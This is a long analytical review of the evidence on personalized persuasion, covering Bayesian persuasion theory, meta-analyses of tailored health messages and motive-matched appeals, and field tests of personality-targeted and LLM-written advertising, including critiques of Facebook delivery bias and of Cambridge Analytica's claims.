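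### Guarding against ignorance, or learning

A persuader without data about the receiver can choose a rule that works tolerably well with any receiver. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) judge such rules by their regret, which is the success rate the persuader would achieve with full knowledge of the receiver's preferences minus the rate the persuader actually achieves. Regret is therefore the value of knowing those preferences, and they calculate it for the worst-case receiver.

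With the two kinds of judge, a prosecutor who always uses the tight investigation has a worst-case regret of 0.2, if the judge is lenient, and one who always uses the loose investigation has a worst-case regret of 0.4, if the judge is strict. Choosing at random, with the loose investigation a third of the time and the tight one otherwise, can lower the worst case to 0.13.

Babichenko and colleagues prove that a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's preferences can't guarantee anything useful when there are many possible states of the world. But if the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states, for instance that a buyer prefers higher quality to lower, the regret (the loss in the probability of persuasion compared with full knowledge) need never exceed 1/*e*, or about 0.37, however many states there are. A sender can know this about buyers in general without any personal data.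 The guarantee is loose, though, since a sender who could persuade 60% of the time with full knowledge might manage only 23% knowing only the ranking.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) deals with a sender who already knows the receiver's preferences to within a small margin. In the prosecutor's case, an error that small matters little if he allows for it. His ideal investigation only just convinces the judge, so a report that brings her to 0.5 gets no convictions if her threshold is really 0.51. But he can aim for 0.52, where the ceiling is still 0.3 ÷ 0.52 = 58%. In this example, most of the value lies in telling a lenient judge from a strict one, and measuring her threshold to the second decimal place adds only about two percentage points.

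A sender who meets receivers repeatedly can learn from the results. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) presents a method whose total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary picks each receiver from a known list of types. Leaving constants aside, that is a loss of about 100 successes over 10,000 rounds, or one in a hundred. But Babichenko and colleagues point out that the framework behind this work measures regret against the best single rule in hindsight, so the sender catches up with the best generic message rather than the best message for each person.

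A sender can gain more from learning when the receiver stays the same. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi and Castiglioni, 2024) shows that the sender's average loss per round shrinks towards zero even when the sender starts out knowing neither the receiver's preferences nor how likely each state is. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the sender must learn about an outside source of information that the receiver also consults. Both approaches rely on repeated rounds with a receiver who doesn't change, which a campaign that reaches each voter a handful of times doesn't get.

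Variety among receivers also makes a good rule harder to compute. According to *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021), no learning method of this kind can stay fast as the number of possible types grows, even with one receiver at a time. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) describes one way round this, in which the sender offers a menu of rules and receivers choose by reporting their type. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* uses such a menu to make learning fast. Self-reports can therefore help a persuader find a good rule even where they don't raise the ceiling on persuasion.

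### When the assumptions fail

All these ceilings assume that the sender can commit to a rule. Law or custom sometimes makes this realistic. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers must register a trial before it begins if they want a major journal to publish it. No similar rule binds the sender of a political leaflet. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that losing the power to commit either lowers the ceiling or leaves it unchanged, so long as the receiver understands the situation. For example, a prosecutor who is free to say anything will always say "guilty", and a judge who knows this will ignore him and acquit everyone.

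The ceiling rises when the receiver doesn't understand the situation. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who runs several experiments and chooses which results to disclose. Suppose the prosecutor runs the loose investigation twice and shows the judge a "guilty" report if he gets one. An innocent defendant's chance of facing such a report rises from 43% to 67%. If the judge thinks there was only one investigation, she convicts 77% of all defendants, which is above the 60% ceiling. If she knows there were two, she realizes that only 39% of defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty, and she convicts nobody.

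In the extreme case, a judge trusts the prosecutor to follow a rule that he is ignoring. She will convict every defendant he calls guilty, so the ceiling on convictions rises to 100%. Concealed personalization could exploit a milder form of this mistake. A reader may give a message more weight if she thinks everyone received the same one than if she knows that someone chose it from many to suit her.

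Incorrect updating can raise or lower the ceiling. If the judge's belief moves only half as far from 0.3 as the evidence warrants, the prosecutor needs a report that is right 70% of the time to bring her to 0.5, and the ceiling falls from 60% to 43%. If her belief moves 50% further than it should, the ceiling rises to 69%. If some judges underreact and others don't, it helps to know which ones do, in the same way that it helps to know their thresholds. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms real receivers, limited rationality may be the reason, since seeing the evidence never leaves a receiver worse off on average if she updates correctly and understands the rule.

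People may also distrust messages they know are personalized. The 50% conviction rate with known judges already accounts for some wariness, because each judge understands that the prosecutor chose the investigation to suit her and updates accordingly. But suppose people are warier still, and a personalized message moves them only 70% as far as the evidence warrants. Even if the prosecutor redesigns both investigations to allow for this, his average falls to 42%, barely above the 40% he could get with a generic investigation that judges trust. If personalized messages move people less than about two-thirds as far as the evidence warrants, he does better with the generic investigation.

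He has that option only if people distrust the message rather than the persuader. If judges discount everything from a prosecutor who keeps files on them, the prosecutor would win convictions in only 32% of cases at the 70% rate, even with a generic investigation.

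## Trials of tailored health messages and of messages matched to motives

Since the late 1980s, health researchers have measured how much tailoring a message to its recipient adds to its persuasiveness, mostly using advice about exercise, diet, smoking and cancer screening. Many of their trials followed participants for months and recorded their behaviour as well as their opinions. Psychologists have run even more experiments matching messages to people's motives and values. Several teams have pooled these studies in meta-analyses. The average results favour personalization, but they depend heavily on what each study compared it with.

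### How a computer tailors a message

A computer-tailored programme usually starts with a questionnaire. A woman who signs up for help with exercise might report her age, how long she walked last week, what stops her from walking more, why she would like to be fitter and whether she plans to act soon. The software uses rules such as "if the obstacle is lack of time, include paragraph 12" to select prewritten paragraphs that fit her answers, and joins them into a letter or web page. If each letter uses one of five paragraphs about readiness, one of six about obstacles and one of four about reasons, a library of 15 paragraphs can produce 120 different letters.

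Health messages are often tailored to a person's readiness to change. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) found 12 trials of tailored messages, all of which used the stages of change model. The model sorts people into five groups: those who don't intend to become active in the next six months, those considering it within six months, those considering it within 30 days, those who have started, and those who have kept it up for at least six months. Someone in the first group might get reasons to exercise, while someone in the last might get advice on avoiding a lapse.

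Tailoring can be much simpler or more elaborate than this. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, reviewed 24 randomized trials among people who had a long-term illness or were at risk of one. Their broad definition of tailoring included mentioning the participant's name, but 20 of the 24 programmes also updated their messages as new information came in, nearly always about how active the participant had been. Seventeen of the trial reports gave no details of the algorithm, so it is hard to tell how closely the messages fitted their recipients.

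The usual assumption about how tailoring works, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), is that people see a tailored message as more relevant and therefore process and understand it better. An early review, *How effective is tailored print communication?*, supports part of this account, finding that people were more likely to read and remember tailored material and rated it as more relevant or credible. Tailoring can also remove whatever doesn't apply, so a non-smoker doesn't have to read advice on quitting before reaching the part about exercise.

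Feedback gives the reader a new reason to act, whereas relevance and attention affect how carefully she reads an argument. If the woman learns that she walks for 60 minutes a week and that the recommended amount is 150, she learns something about herself that a generic leaflet couldn't tell her. A trial that combines feedback with relevance and attention can't show which of them produced the result.

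### What the pooled trials found

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar and colleagues, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health materials, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between getting the tailored version and changing one's behaviour was *r* = 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, this correlation would mean that 53.7 in every 100 did so with tailored materials and 46.3 in every 100 without them.

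Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010), in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, covered 88 programmes from 1988 to 2009. Cherian, Warlen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, put the total number of participants at 106,243 and report that 56% of women in the tailored groups kept up with mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups. The difference is six more women in every 100, or a relative increase of 12%. Trevena and colleagues warn that relative figures for risk tend to make a change seem larger and harder to understand.

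A third meta-analysis, by Lustria and colleagues (2013), covered web-based tailoring. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) cites all three as examples of small average effects, below *r* = 0.10.

The table gives the results in standard deviations, so that an effect of 0.5 means a shift of half the typical spread between individuals.

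| Meta-analysis | Comparison group | Studies | Participants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noar and colleagues, print | Mixed | 57 | 58,454 | 0.15 |
| Krebs and colleagues, computer-tailored | Inactive controls | 88 | 106,243 | Under 0.2 |
| Hao and colleagues, physical activity | General health information | 9 | 3,992 | 0.16 |
| Hao and colleagues, physical activity | No message | 10 | 3,136 | 0.29 |

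The label "inactive controls" comes from *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of earlier reviews. If the controls got no comparable programme, the six extra mammograms per 100 women include any that a good generic reminder would have produced.

Hao and colleagues report the two comparisons separately. Subtracting one average from the other suggests that general information alone would have produced roughly half of the benefit over no message. This estimate is rough, because the two averages come mostly from different trials. An effect of 0.16 is small, but close to the 0.15 that Hao and colleagues cite for exercise programmes led by physiotherapists.

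One trial, among inactive heart patients, appears in both comparisons. On its measure of activity, the two tailored groups gained about 110 and 108 units, the group that got general information gained 74, and the group that got no message gained 78. The tailored messages clearly did better than the general information, but the trial is a weak test of whether a tailored message can beat a good generic one, because the general information did no better than no message.

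### One trial in six

The choice of comparison had an even clearer effect in the review by Latimer and colleagues. Six of the 12 trials compared tailored advice on physical activity with no message or a message about something else, and all six found a statistically significant benefit. The other six compared it with generic advice on physical activity. Only one of these found a significant benefit, and three more favored tailored advice, but not significantly.

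These counts can mislead, because whether a result is significant depends on the number of people as well as the size of the effect. If tailoring had a true advantage of 0.16 standard deviations over generic advice, six trials with 100 people in each group would produce only about one significant result in total. A single trial would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. The one-in-six result is therefore evidence against a large gain from tailoring, but it is compatible with a small one.

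Latimer and colleagues suggest another explanation. Many of the generic messages suited people who were already active, and about 40% of participants in most of the trials were already active. They describe this as a possible confound, since the generic message was in effect tailored to part of the sample. But it is a strength for measuring the gain from personalization, because any benefit over a good generic message has to come from the people that message doesn't suit. If tailoring helped the other 60% by 0.25 standard deviations and did nothing for the 40%, the average gain would be 0.15 standard deviations.

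Latimer and colleagues concluded that tailoring messages about physical activity was not essential, but recommended it where it was easy and cheap. They were more definite that people should get some message, tailored or not.

Tailoring may help more with other behaviours. A review by Kroeze and colleagues, summarized in *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, found significant effects of tailored programmes in 20 of 26 nutrition studies but only 3 of 11 studies of physical activity. The evidence was most consistent for eating less fat. One possible reason is that people generally know whether they exercise but have little idea how much fat they eat, so they learn more from feedback about fat. *How effective is tailored print communication?* found more behaviour change from tailored than from similar untailored print in six of eight comparisons,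 across several health topics.

The measured effect of health programmes in general also depends on what they are compared with. In a meta-analysis of computer-delivered programmes on alcohol and tobacco, the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations against a placebo and 0.10 against another active programme. Most comparisons with an active programme showed effects close to zero. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* rates the meta-analysis as critically low in quality.

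### Small trials, self-reports and extra contact

Even the effect of 0.16 that Hao and colleagues found in comparisons with general information may be too high. The effects in the three largest trials were 0.11, 0.04 and 0.03. These average about 0.06 using the meta-analysis's weights, while the remaining entries average 0.24. The largest effect, 0.53, came from a trial with only 139 people. Two of the nine entries are from the same trial of cancer survivors at different follow-up times, so the meta-analysis counts some people twice.

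Small trials would show larger effects than big ones if researchers or journals tended to leave disappointing small trials unpublished, and might also do so if the small trials offered more intensive help. Egger's test, a test of whether trials' results are related to their size, was significant for the comparison with general information (*p* = 0.02), but another test for publication bias was not. Hao and colleagues also estimated the averages with the apparently missing trials added, but the paper seems to have swapped the labels on the two results. With the labels switched back, the averages fall from 0.16 to 0.14 against general information and from 0.29 to 0.23 against no message. With so few trials, none of these methods can detect publication bias reliably.

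Self-reports are another weakness. All 12 trials that Latimer and colleagues reviewed relied on participants' own accounts of their activity. Someone who has just read that she walks too little, and knows the researchers hope she will walk more, may overstate her progress. In the comparison with general information, Hao and colleagues found an average effect of 0.20 where people reported their own activity and 0.12 where a pedometer or similar device measured it. The second figure wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). Only 5 of the 24 trials kept participants unaware of their group.

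Tailored programmes often give people more than a better-fitting message. The trials in the review by Hao and colleagues lasted ten months on average, and the messages sometimes came with a rehabilitation programme or tools for setting goals and monitoring progress. Noar and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied with the number of contacts. Among the physical activity trials in the 2010 review, all eight that sent tailored material more than once showed at least a trend towards a benefit, compared with two of the four that sent it once. If the comparison group got a single leaflet or nothing, part of the advantage may come from regular contact rather than from the tailoring.

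Krebs and colleagues found that effects shrank after programmes ended, but lasted better when programmes reassessed people and updated their advice than when they relied on one assessment. Reassessment gives the software more accurate information about each person, but it also gives participants another reminder, so either could explain why the effects lasted better.

A trial can separate the effect of a message's fit from the effect of being contacted by sending everyone similar material and varying only who gets which version. Blissmer and McAuley did this with 196 employees, in a trial described in the table *Quality assessment of message tailoring studies*. Over four months, one group got monthly mailings for their current stage of change, while a second got only material for other stages. A third group got a standard message about physical activity, and a fourth got a message about something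 else. The tailored mailings did not do significantly better than the standard message, but with about 49 people in each group, the trial had only around a 12% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.16 standard deviations. Comparing the matched mailings with the mismatched ones controls for length and contact, but the difference also includes any harm the mismatched messages did.

These trials also provide little evidence about which facts about a person are useful for tailoring messages. Hao and colleagues compared programmes based on different theories of behaviour and found no strong evidence that any theory or tailoring strategy worked better than the others.

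### Matching messages to motives

Researchers who tailor health messages usually assume that people want much the same things but differ in what they believe or do. If someone doubts that sunscreen protects her health, the tailored message explains that it does. Motivational matching allows for the possibility that people may also want different things. If she cares more about her appearance than her health, the matched message explains how sunscreen protects her appearance.

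Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motives, with 206,482 participants. The motives included cultural and moral values, the desire for social approval, and a tendency to focus on gains or on avoiding losses. In research on volunteering, people who wanted to build relationships responded better to messages about networking, while altruistic people responded better to messages about the benefits to society. In other experiments, people whose behaviour is strongly guided by social concerns responded more to appeals to social norms, while people less guided by them responded more to claims about a product's quality.

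The average effect across attitudes, intentions, self-reported behaviour and observed behaviour was *r* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). If half of all participants respond favourably, as assumed before, this means that 60 in every 100 do so with matched messages and 40 in every 100 with the comparison messages. The effect is more than twice the one Noar and colleagues found for tailored print. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues had predicted a larger effect because they reasoned that motives are more central to a person than age or beliefs about risk.

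But experiments on motives mostly compared a matched message with a mismatched one, while tailoring trials usually compared a tailored message with general information or no message. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that researchers have often treated generic messages as mismatched, although they may suit much of the audience. American advertisements commonly appeal to individualist values and Korean ones to collectivist values, so each already fits many of the people who see it. A message that conflicts with someone's motives, such as a conservative appeal shown to a liberal, can backfire. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the largest effects when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives. They note that if most of the benefit comes from avoiding such conflicts, one generic message might do about as well without the need to assess everybody.

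Effects were also larger when researchers matched messages to the context than to differences between individuals. For example, advertisements work better when they emphasize taste for chocolate and nutrition for granola bars, because people usually eat them for different reasons. An advertiser who learns this can write a better advertisement for each product and show it to everyone, without any personalization.

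The same problem arises when experimenters create the motive themselves. Some studies first prompt participants to think about a value, such as their ties to other people, and then show them a message that appeals to it. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects in studies that manipulated the motive than in those that measured it. Creating a motive doesn't require personalization, because a persuader could send everyone the same prompt and message. Matching messages to motives that people already have therefore probably improves on a good generic message by well under *r* = 0.20.

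An effect of 0.20 would also be implausibly large for the gain from personalizing political messages. It equals about 0.41 standard deviations, or 12 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. The total effect of GPT-4's generic messages on NATO and other issues was only about half that.

Selective publication could inflate the average too. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which limits their freedom to pick favourable analyses but can't recover studies that were never published. The 702 tests averaged 294 participants each. At that size, *r* has to exceed about 0.11 to be statistically significant, so if significant results were more likely to be published, many of the small effects would be missing. Results varied a good deal between studies, and some experiments found that matching made no difference or made a message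 less persuasive.

### From health advice to contested opinions

If the advantage of 0.16 standard deviations over general health information were the same for political opinions, it would equal nearly 5 points on the same opinion scale. The gain in the chatbot experiments mentioned earlier was 0.43 points, less than a tenth as much. Weaknesses in the health trials may explain part of the difference, since the effect in the three largest was 0.06, which would equal about 2 points. But health and politics also differ in ways that make tailoring more useful for health.

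People who join a trial about exercise often want to exercise more, or at least don't object to the idea. The programme can help them plan and deal with obstacles, and no one is arguing against exercise. Someone who opposes a policy may not share the persuader's goal. She may also have heard the case against the policy and have friends who agree with it. Removing irrelevant material from a message won't help much if she has read the argument and rejects it.

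Feedback is also harder to reproduce in political persuasion. A pedometer can show a person that she walks less than she thought, but few comparable measurements bear on whether her country should support NATO. A political persuader could give her new, personal information about how a tax proposal would affect her household. On many other issues, facts about her can only help the persuader choose an argument.

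Health trials could also understate how much personalization can change opinions, because behaviour is usually harder to change. A person may fully agree with a letter about exercise and still not find the time, whereas changing a survey answer takes no effort. Studies of motivational matching avoid this problem when they measure attitudes, but their averages are hard to apply to a real campaign because they include mismatched messages and motives created by the experiment.

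In politics, the closest equivalent to the exercise questionnaire may be asking people why they hold a view and then responding to their reasons, as GPT-4 did when it argued with believers in conspiracy theories.

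## Field tests of advertising matched to personality

Few people will fill in a questionnaire before they see an advertisement, so advertisers can't usually tailor messages the way health programmes do. Early work on matching advertisements to personality relied on surveys. In 2012, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen found that participants reported more positive attitudes and stronger intentions to buy when a mobile phone advertisement suited their personality. But people don't always buy what they say they will, and an advertiser would still have needed a personality test from each customer.

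In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) inferred personality from Facebook likes instead of a questionnaire, and measured clicks and purchases in three real campaigns that reached 3.7 million people. The results became the best-known field evidence for psychological targeting and started a dispute about whether an advertising platform can run a fair test of it.

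### Likes in place of a questionnaire

Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes, but not by their extraversion. To find likes that indicated extraversion or introversion, Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took personality tests and could share their likes. For each like, they averaged the extraversion scores of the users who had it. They left out likes with fewer than 400 users and likes whose users stood out on any of the other four traits in the standard five-trait model of personality. From the rest, they chose the likes with the highest and lowest averages, such as "Making People Laugh" for extraversion and "Stargate" for introversion. For a second campaign, they chose likes that indicated high or low openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. These included "Philosophy" for high openness and "Farm Town" for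 low.

A single like is weak evidence of personality. Users with the extraverted likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and users with the introverted likes averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores vary as much within each audience as they do in general, a random member of the extraverted audience would be more extraverted than a random member of the introverted one about 70% of the time. Matz and colleagues therefore consider their results a conservative estimate of what psychological targeting could achieve. Even a model that used about 170 likes per person predicted extraversion with a correlation of only 0.4, as the psychologist Sander van der Linden notes in *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* (2023).

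### Three campaigns

The first campaign sold cosmetics to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. One for extraverts showed a woman dancing, with the line "Dance like nobody is watching (but they totally are)". One for introverts showed a woman doing her make-up alone at home, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Both sets ran for a week, each shown to an extraverted audience and an introverted one. They reached 3.1 million people, of whom 10,346 clicked and 390 bought something. Matched and mismatched advertisements drew clicks at the same rate, 0.33%, but matched ones produced 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with 9.8 for mismatched ones, a ratio of 1.54.

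The second campaign promoted a crossword app to Americans, with one advertisement for curious, imaginative people and another for traditional, down-to-earth ones. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installations. Matching raised the click rate from 1.1% to 1.5% and the installation rate from 0.51% to 0.66%.

The third campaign compared tailored text with a games company's standard text and had no mismatched audience. The company already aimed its advertising at American women aged 35 and over who liked similar games, and myPersonality data suggested that this audience was fairly introverted. The standard text included "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!" and the tailored text included "How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Among 534,250 people, the tailored text raised the click rate from 0.56% to 0.73% and the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%.

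The company's standard text is a better baseline than a mismatched message. But the tailored text was also a single message for the whole audience, so the result mainly shows that knowing an audience's average personality can help an advertiser write a better generic message. Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that the tailored text did not do better only because it was more appealing in general.

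### Comparing with the best single advertisement

The first two campaigns had no generic advertisement. But each style ran in both audiences, so we can estimate the result of showing everyone the same style.

| Campaign and audience | Matched ad, sales or installations per 100,000 | Mismatched ad, sales or installations per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Cosmetics, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
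| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Without personality data, a cosmetics retailer would have done best by showing everyone the introverted advertisements, which sold about 13.6 items per 100,000 people across the two audiences. Matching the advertisements to personality raised this to about 15.1, an 11% improvement, or about 48 extra sales among the 3.1 million people in the campaign. All of the extra sales come from extraverts buying more after seeing the extraverted advertisements than after seeing the introverted ones, and that difference is not statistically significant (*p* is about 0.10).

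For the crossword app, the estimated gain from matching is zero. The advertisement for people low in openness did much better than the other one among them and at least as well among people high in openness, so the advertiser could have shown it to everyone.

Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, argued that the findings refute the claim that psychological targeting is powerful enough to need regulation. They objected that an advertisement aimed at the wrong people is a weaker comparison than an untargeted one. Their institute receives some funding from Facebook. The researchers behind the campaigns replied that they had controlled for each advertisement's overall performance, which they considered more rigorous than testing the advertisements for quality beforehand.

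That control helps show that the two audiences responded differently, but not that they needed different advertisements. In the crossword campaign, the difference in performance between the two advertisements clearly depended on the audience (*p* < 0.001), but the same advertisement was the best or nearly the best choice for both audiences.

The retailer's spending per sale was about £8.06 with matched advertisements, compared with £8.91 for the introverted style alone and £12.66 for mismatched advertisements. If matching costs almost nothing, saving 85 pence a sale over the introverted style alone is worthwhile for an advertiser, but it does not amount to mass control over what people buy.

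### How a delivery algorithm can create a matching effect

All these comparisons assume that the people who saw each advertisement were otherwise alike. In a 2018 letter, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to advertisements. Some people may have seen both styles. More importantly, advertising platforms try to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so two advertisements with the same target audience can reach different people within it.

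An invented example shows how this could create a false matching effect. Suppose the style of a cosmetics advertisement makes no difference to what anyone buys. In each audience, one woman in five is a keen buyer. Keen buyers make 40 purchases per 100,000 people reached, and everyone else makes 5. If the platform showed the advertisements at random, both styles would get 12 purchases per 100,000.

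Now suppose the platform's data from earlier campaigns show that introverted keen buyers tend to click on calm pictures and extraverted ones on lively pictures. In the introverted audience, the algorithm therefore shows the calm advertisement to a group that is 30% keen buyers, and the lively one to a group that is only 10% keen buyers. The calm advertisement gets 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 purchases per 100,000, and the lively one gets 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5. In the extraverted audience, the figures are reversed. Matching appears to raise sales by 82%, although neither advertisement persuaded anybody. In the terms used at the start, this is successful targeting that looks like successful personalization in the results.

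The researchers replied that Facebook's optimization was extremely unlikely to explain the same kind of result in several studies with different methods. This is a good answer to a simple bias, in which Facebook sends the calm advertisement to better customers in both audiences. That would make the advertisement look better in both, without creating a matching effect. The reply is less convincing if the algorithm itself matches advertisements to people, as in the example.

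The published figures can't settle the matter. In the cosmetics campaign, 4.6% of people who clicked on a matched advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. The matched advertisement may have made people more willing to buy, or Facebook may have shown it to people who were already more willing. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Unequal spending could account for some of that difference, but randomly splitting one audience in half would not have produced it.

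Later research made the objection more serious. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination Through Optimization*, ran real job and housing ads on Facebook and found that the platform delivered them unevenly by gender and race, even with neutral targeting settings. The content of the ads and the advertiser's budget both affected who saw them.

The researchers had hoped that others would repeat their tests with Facebook's newer A/B testing tools, which divide an audience between two versions of an advertisement. But Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that these tools don't solve the problem, because the platform's algorithm still chooses the most promising people for each version. The people who see one version can therefore differ from those who see the other, which Braun and Schwartz call "divergent delivery".

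Changing an advertisement's text can be enough to change who sees it. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues advertised a *Guardian* travel article on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook, with the audience restricted only to the United Kingdom. When the advertisement was only a picture, men made up 63% of the people it reached. With text in a style intended for women, the share fell to 54%. Two of the three kinds of text written for older adults reduced the share of viewers aged 55 or over from 14% to 8%.

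### Later tests with political and AI-written advertisements

Researchers can avoid divergent delivery by controlling the whole setting, as Zarouali and colleagues did in 2020 when they built a fake social network that looked like Facebook. As van der Linden describes the experiment, 230 people wrote their own profiles, and an algorithm used the text to identify 75 introverts and 81 extraverts. These 156 people then saw an advertisement for the Dutch green party in their feed. The version for extraverts included the phrase "bring out the hero in you", and the other had text to suit introverts. People's stated likelihood of voting for the party, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 35% higher when the advertisement matched their personality.

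Van der Linden calls this clear causal evidence that political microtargeting works. The experiment avoids the problem with Facebook's algorithm, but it again compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. The sample was also so small that the experiment would either miss a small effect or exaggerate it. If 78 people saw a matched advertisement and 78 a mismatched one, and the standard deviation of their answers was 1.8 points, a difference would have to be nearly 0.6 points to be statistically significant. An increase of 35% from an average of 3 would be more than a point, which is a very large change for a few words around an advertisement.

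Lee de Wit, in a study van der Linden also recounts, tried to change opinions that people already held. The study presented arguments for leaving the European Union to about 400 British people who supported remaining. Some versions, meant for conscientious people, warned of "disorder" and called for systematic control of immigration. Participants found arguments that suited their personality more credible, and were more willing to vote for a party that made them. However, the study took place outside social media, and van der Linden doesn't mention a generic version of the arguments.

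El Fraihi and colleagues did compare tailored advertisements with generic ones, but they tailored them to age and gender, not personality. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write advertisements for men, women, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults aged 55 or over. One kind of tailoring changed the tone and form of address, another added themes associated with the group, and a third emphasized the parts of the article most likely to interest the group. The researchers showed each group the three tailored versions, a generic version and a picture with no text, and counted likes, shares, comments and saves.

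None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall. Across the four groups, about 22.0% of people engaged with the tailored versions and 20.6% with the generic one. About 2,400 people saw the generic version, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about −0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. An 11% improvement, like the one estimated for the cosmetics campaign, would be 2.3 points, so the experiment can't rule it out.

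The picture with no text also drew engagement from 20.6% of people, so the generic message did no better than no message. This suggests that wording probably doesn't matter much in that setting, and personalizing it can't improve much. The experiment is therefore even less informative about the ceiling on persuasion. Likes and shares also don't measure persuasion.

El Fraihi and colleagues ran these comparisons with Meta's A/B testing tool, which they note isn't a true randomized experiment. Six of the twelve tailored versions cost less per engagement than the generic version shown to the same group, three cost the same and three cost more. The largest saving was among young adults, for whom text in a youthful tone cost €0.10 per engagement, compared with €0.13 for generic text. An advertiser who tries several versions may therefore save money by personalizing, even if it persuades no one.

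### Cambridge Analytica

Public fear of psychological targeting comes much more from Cambridge Analytica than from any experiment. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, put the company in touch with David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski, who had used the myPersonality app to predict traits from Facebook likes. Van der Linden writes that the two withdrew when they realized the company didn't want to fund academic research. Kogan then built a similar app, This Is Your Digital Life, and was later accused of selling the company Facebook data on 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump, and possibly for a campaign to leave the European Union.

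Much less is known about the quality of its predictions. Kogan told van der Linden in 2016, before the scandal, that his models were not very accurate. Kogan was selling data and had little reason to understate its quality, though he said this after van der Linden had declined to buy any.

The claims about Cambridge Analytica's influence came largely from people who had worked there. *The Shaky Science Behind Cambridge Analytica's Psychographics* (BloombergQuint, 2018) reports that the whistleblower Christopher Wylie compared winning votes for Trump to persuading people to buy Crocs. It argues that the company was really selling the idea that it could perform "psychological alchemy". The science the company drew on showed that likes can predict scores on a personality test, but the company would also have needed advertisements that changed the votes of people with those scores. None of these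 accounts includes a controlled comparison between voters who saw the company's matched advertisements and similar voters who saw something else.

The field tests of consumer advertising can't fill the gap. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the 2017 research confirmed that psychological targeting works for "digital mass persuasion". A contributor to Mobile Marketing Magazine who claims to have pioneered the Facebook study makes a similar case for matched advertising in *Psychological targeting*. The contributor also cautions against "extreme claims" in light of the company's supposed effect on the election.

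The 2016 presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote intention by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. If matching by personality improved on the best generic advertisement by 11%, as it may have done for cosmetics, it would add roughly 0.08 points. Political advertisements might benefit much more or much less than cosmetics do, but anyone claiming that psychological targeting decided the election would need evidence of an effect many times larger.

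### When the personalization shows

The cosmetics advertisements gave viewers no sign that their likes had determined which style they saw. An advertisement that is obviously meant for someone of the reader's age or sex can put the reader off. In the experiment by El Fraihi and colleagues, 14% of adults aged 55 or over responded to text written in a tone intended for them, compared with 19% for the generic text.

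The researchers also showed the advertisements to 800 people in a survey. Each person chose the most appealing of the generic version and three versions tailored to their group, or expressed no preference. About 42% of men, 42% of women and 37% of young adults chose the generic version. Older adults slightly preferred text with themes associated with their age. But when asked what would appeal to other people like them, they most often picked the text in the older tone, which had done badly on the platform. If older people misjudge what their own age group likes, a language model or a copywriter can easily misjudge it too.

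Personalized advertising still seems slightly more effective on average than non-personalized advertising. In *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments because earlier work had found that personalization could either help or harm. Randhawa's trade press article, *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, reports that they found a small advantage and no sign of publication bias. She advises advertisers to make a message relevant without trying to prove that they know who the reader is.

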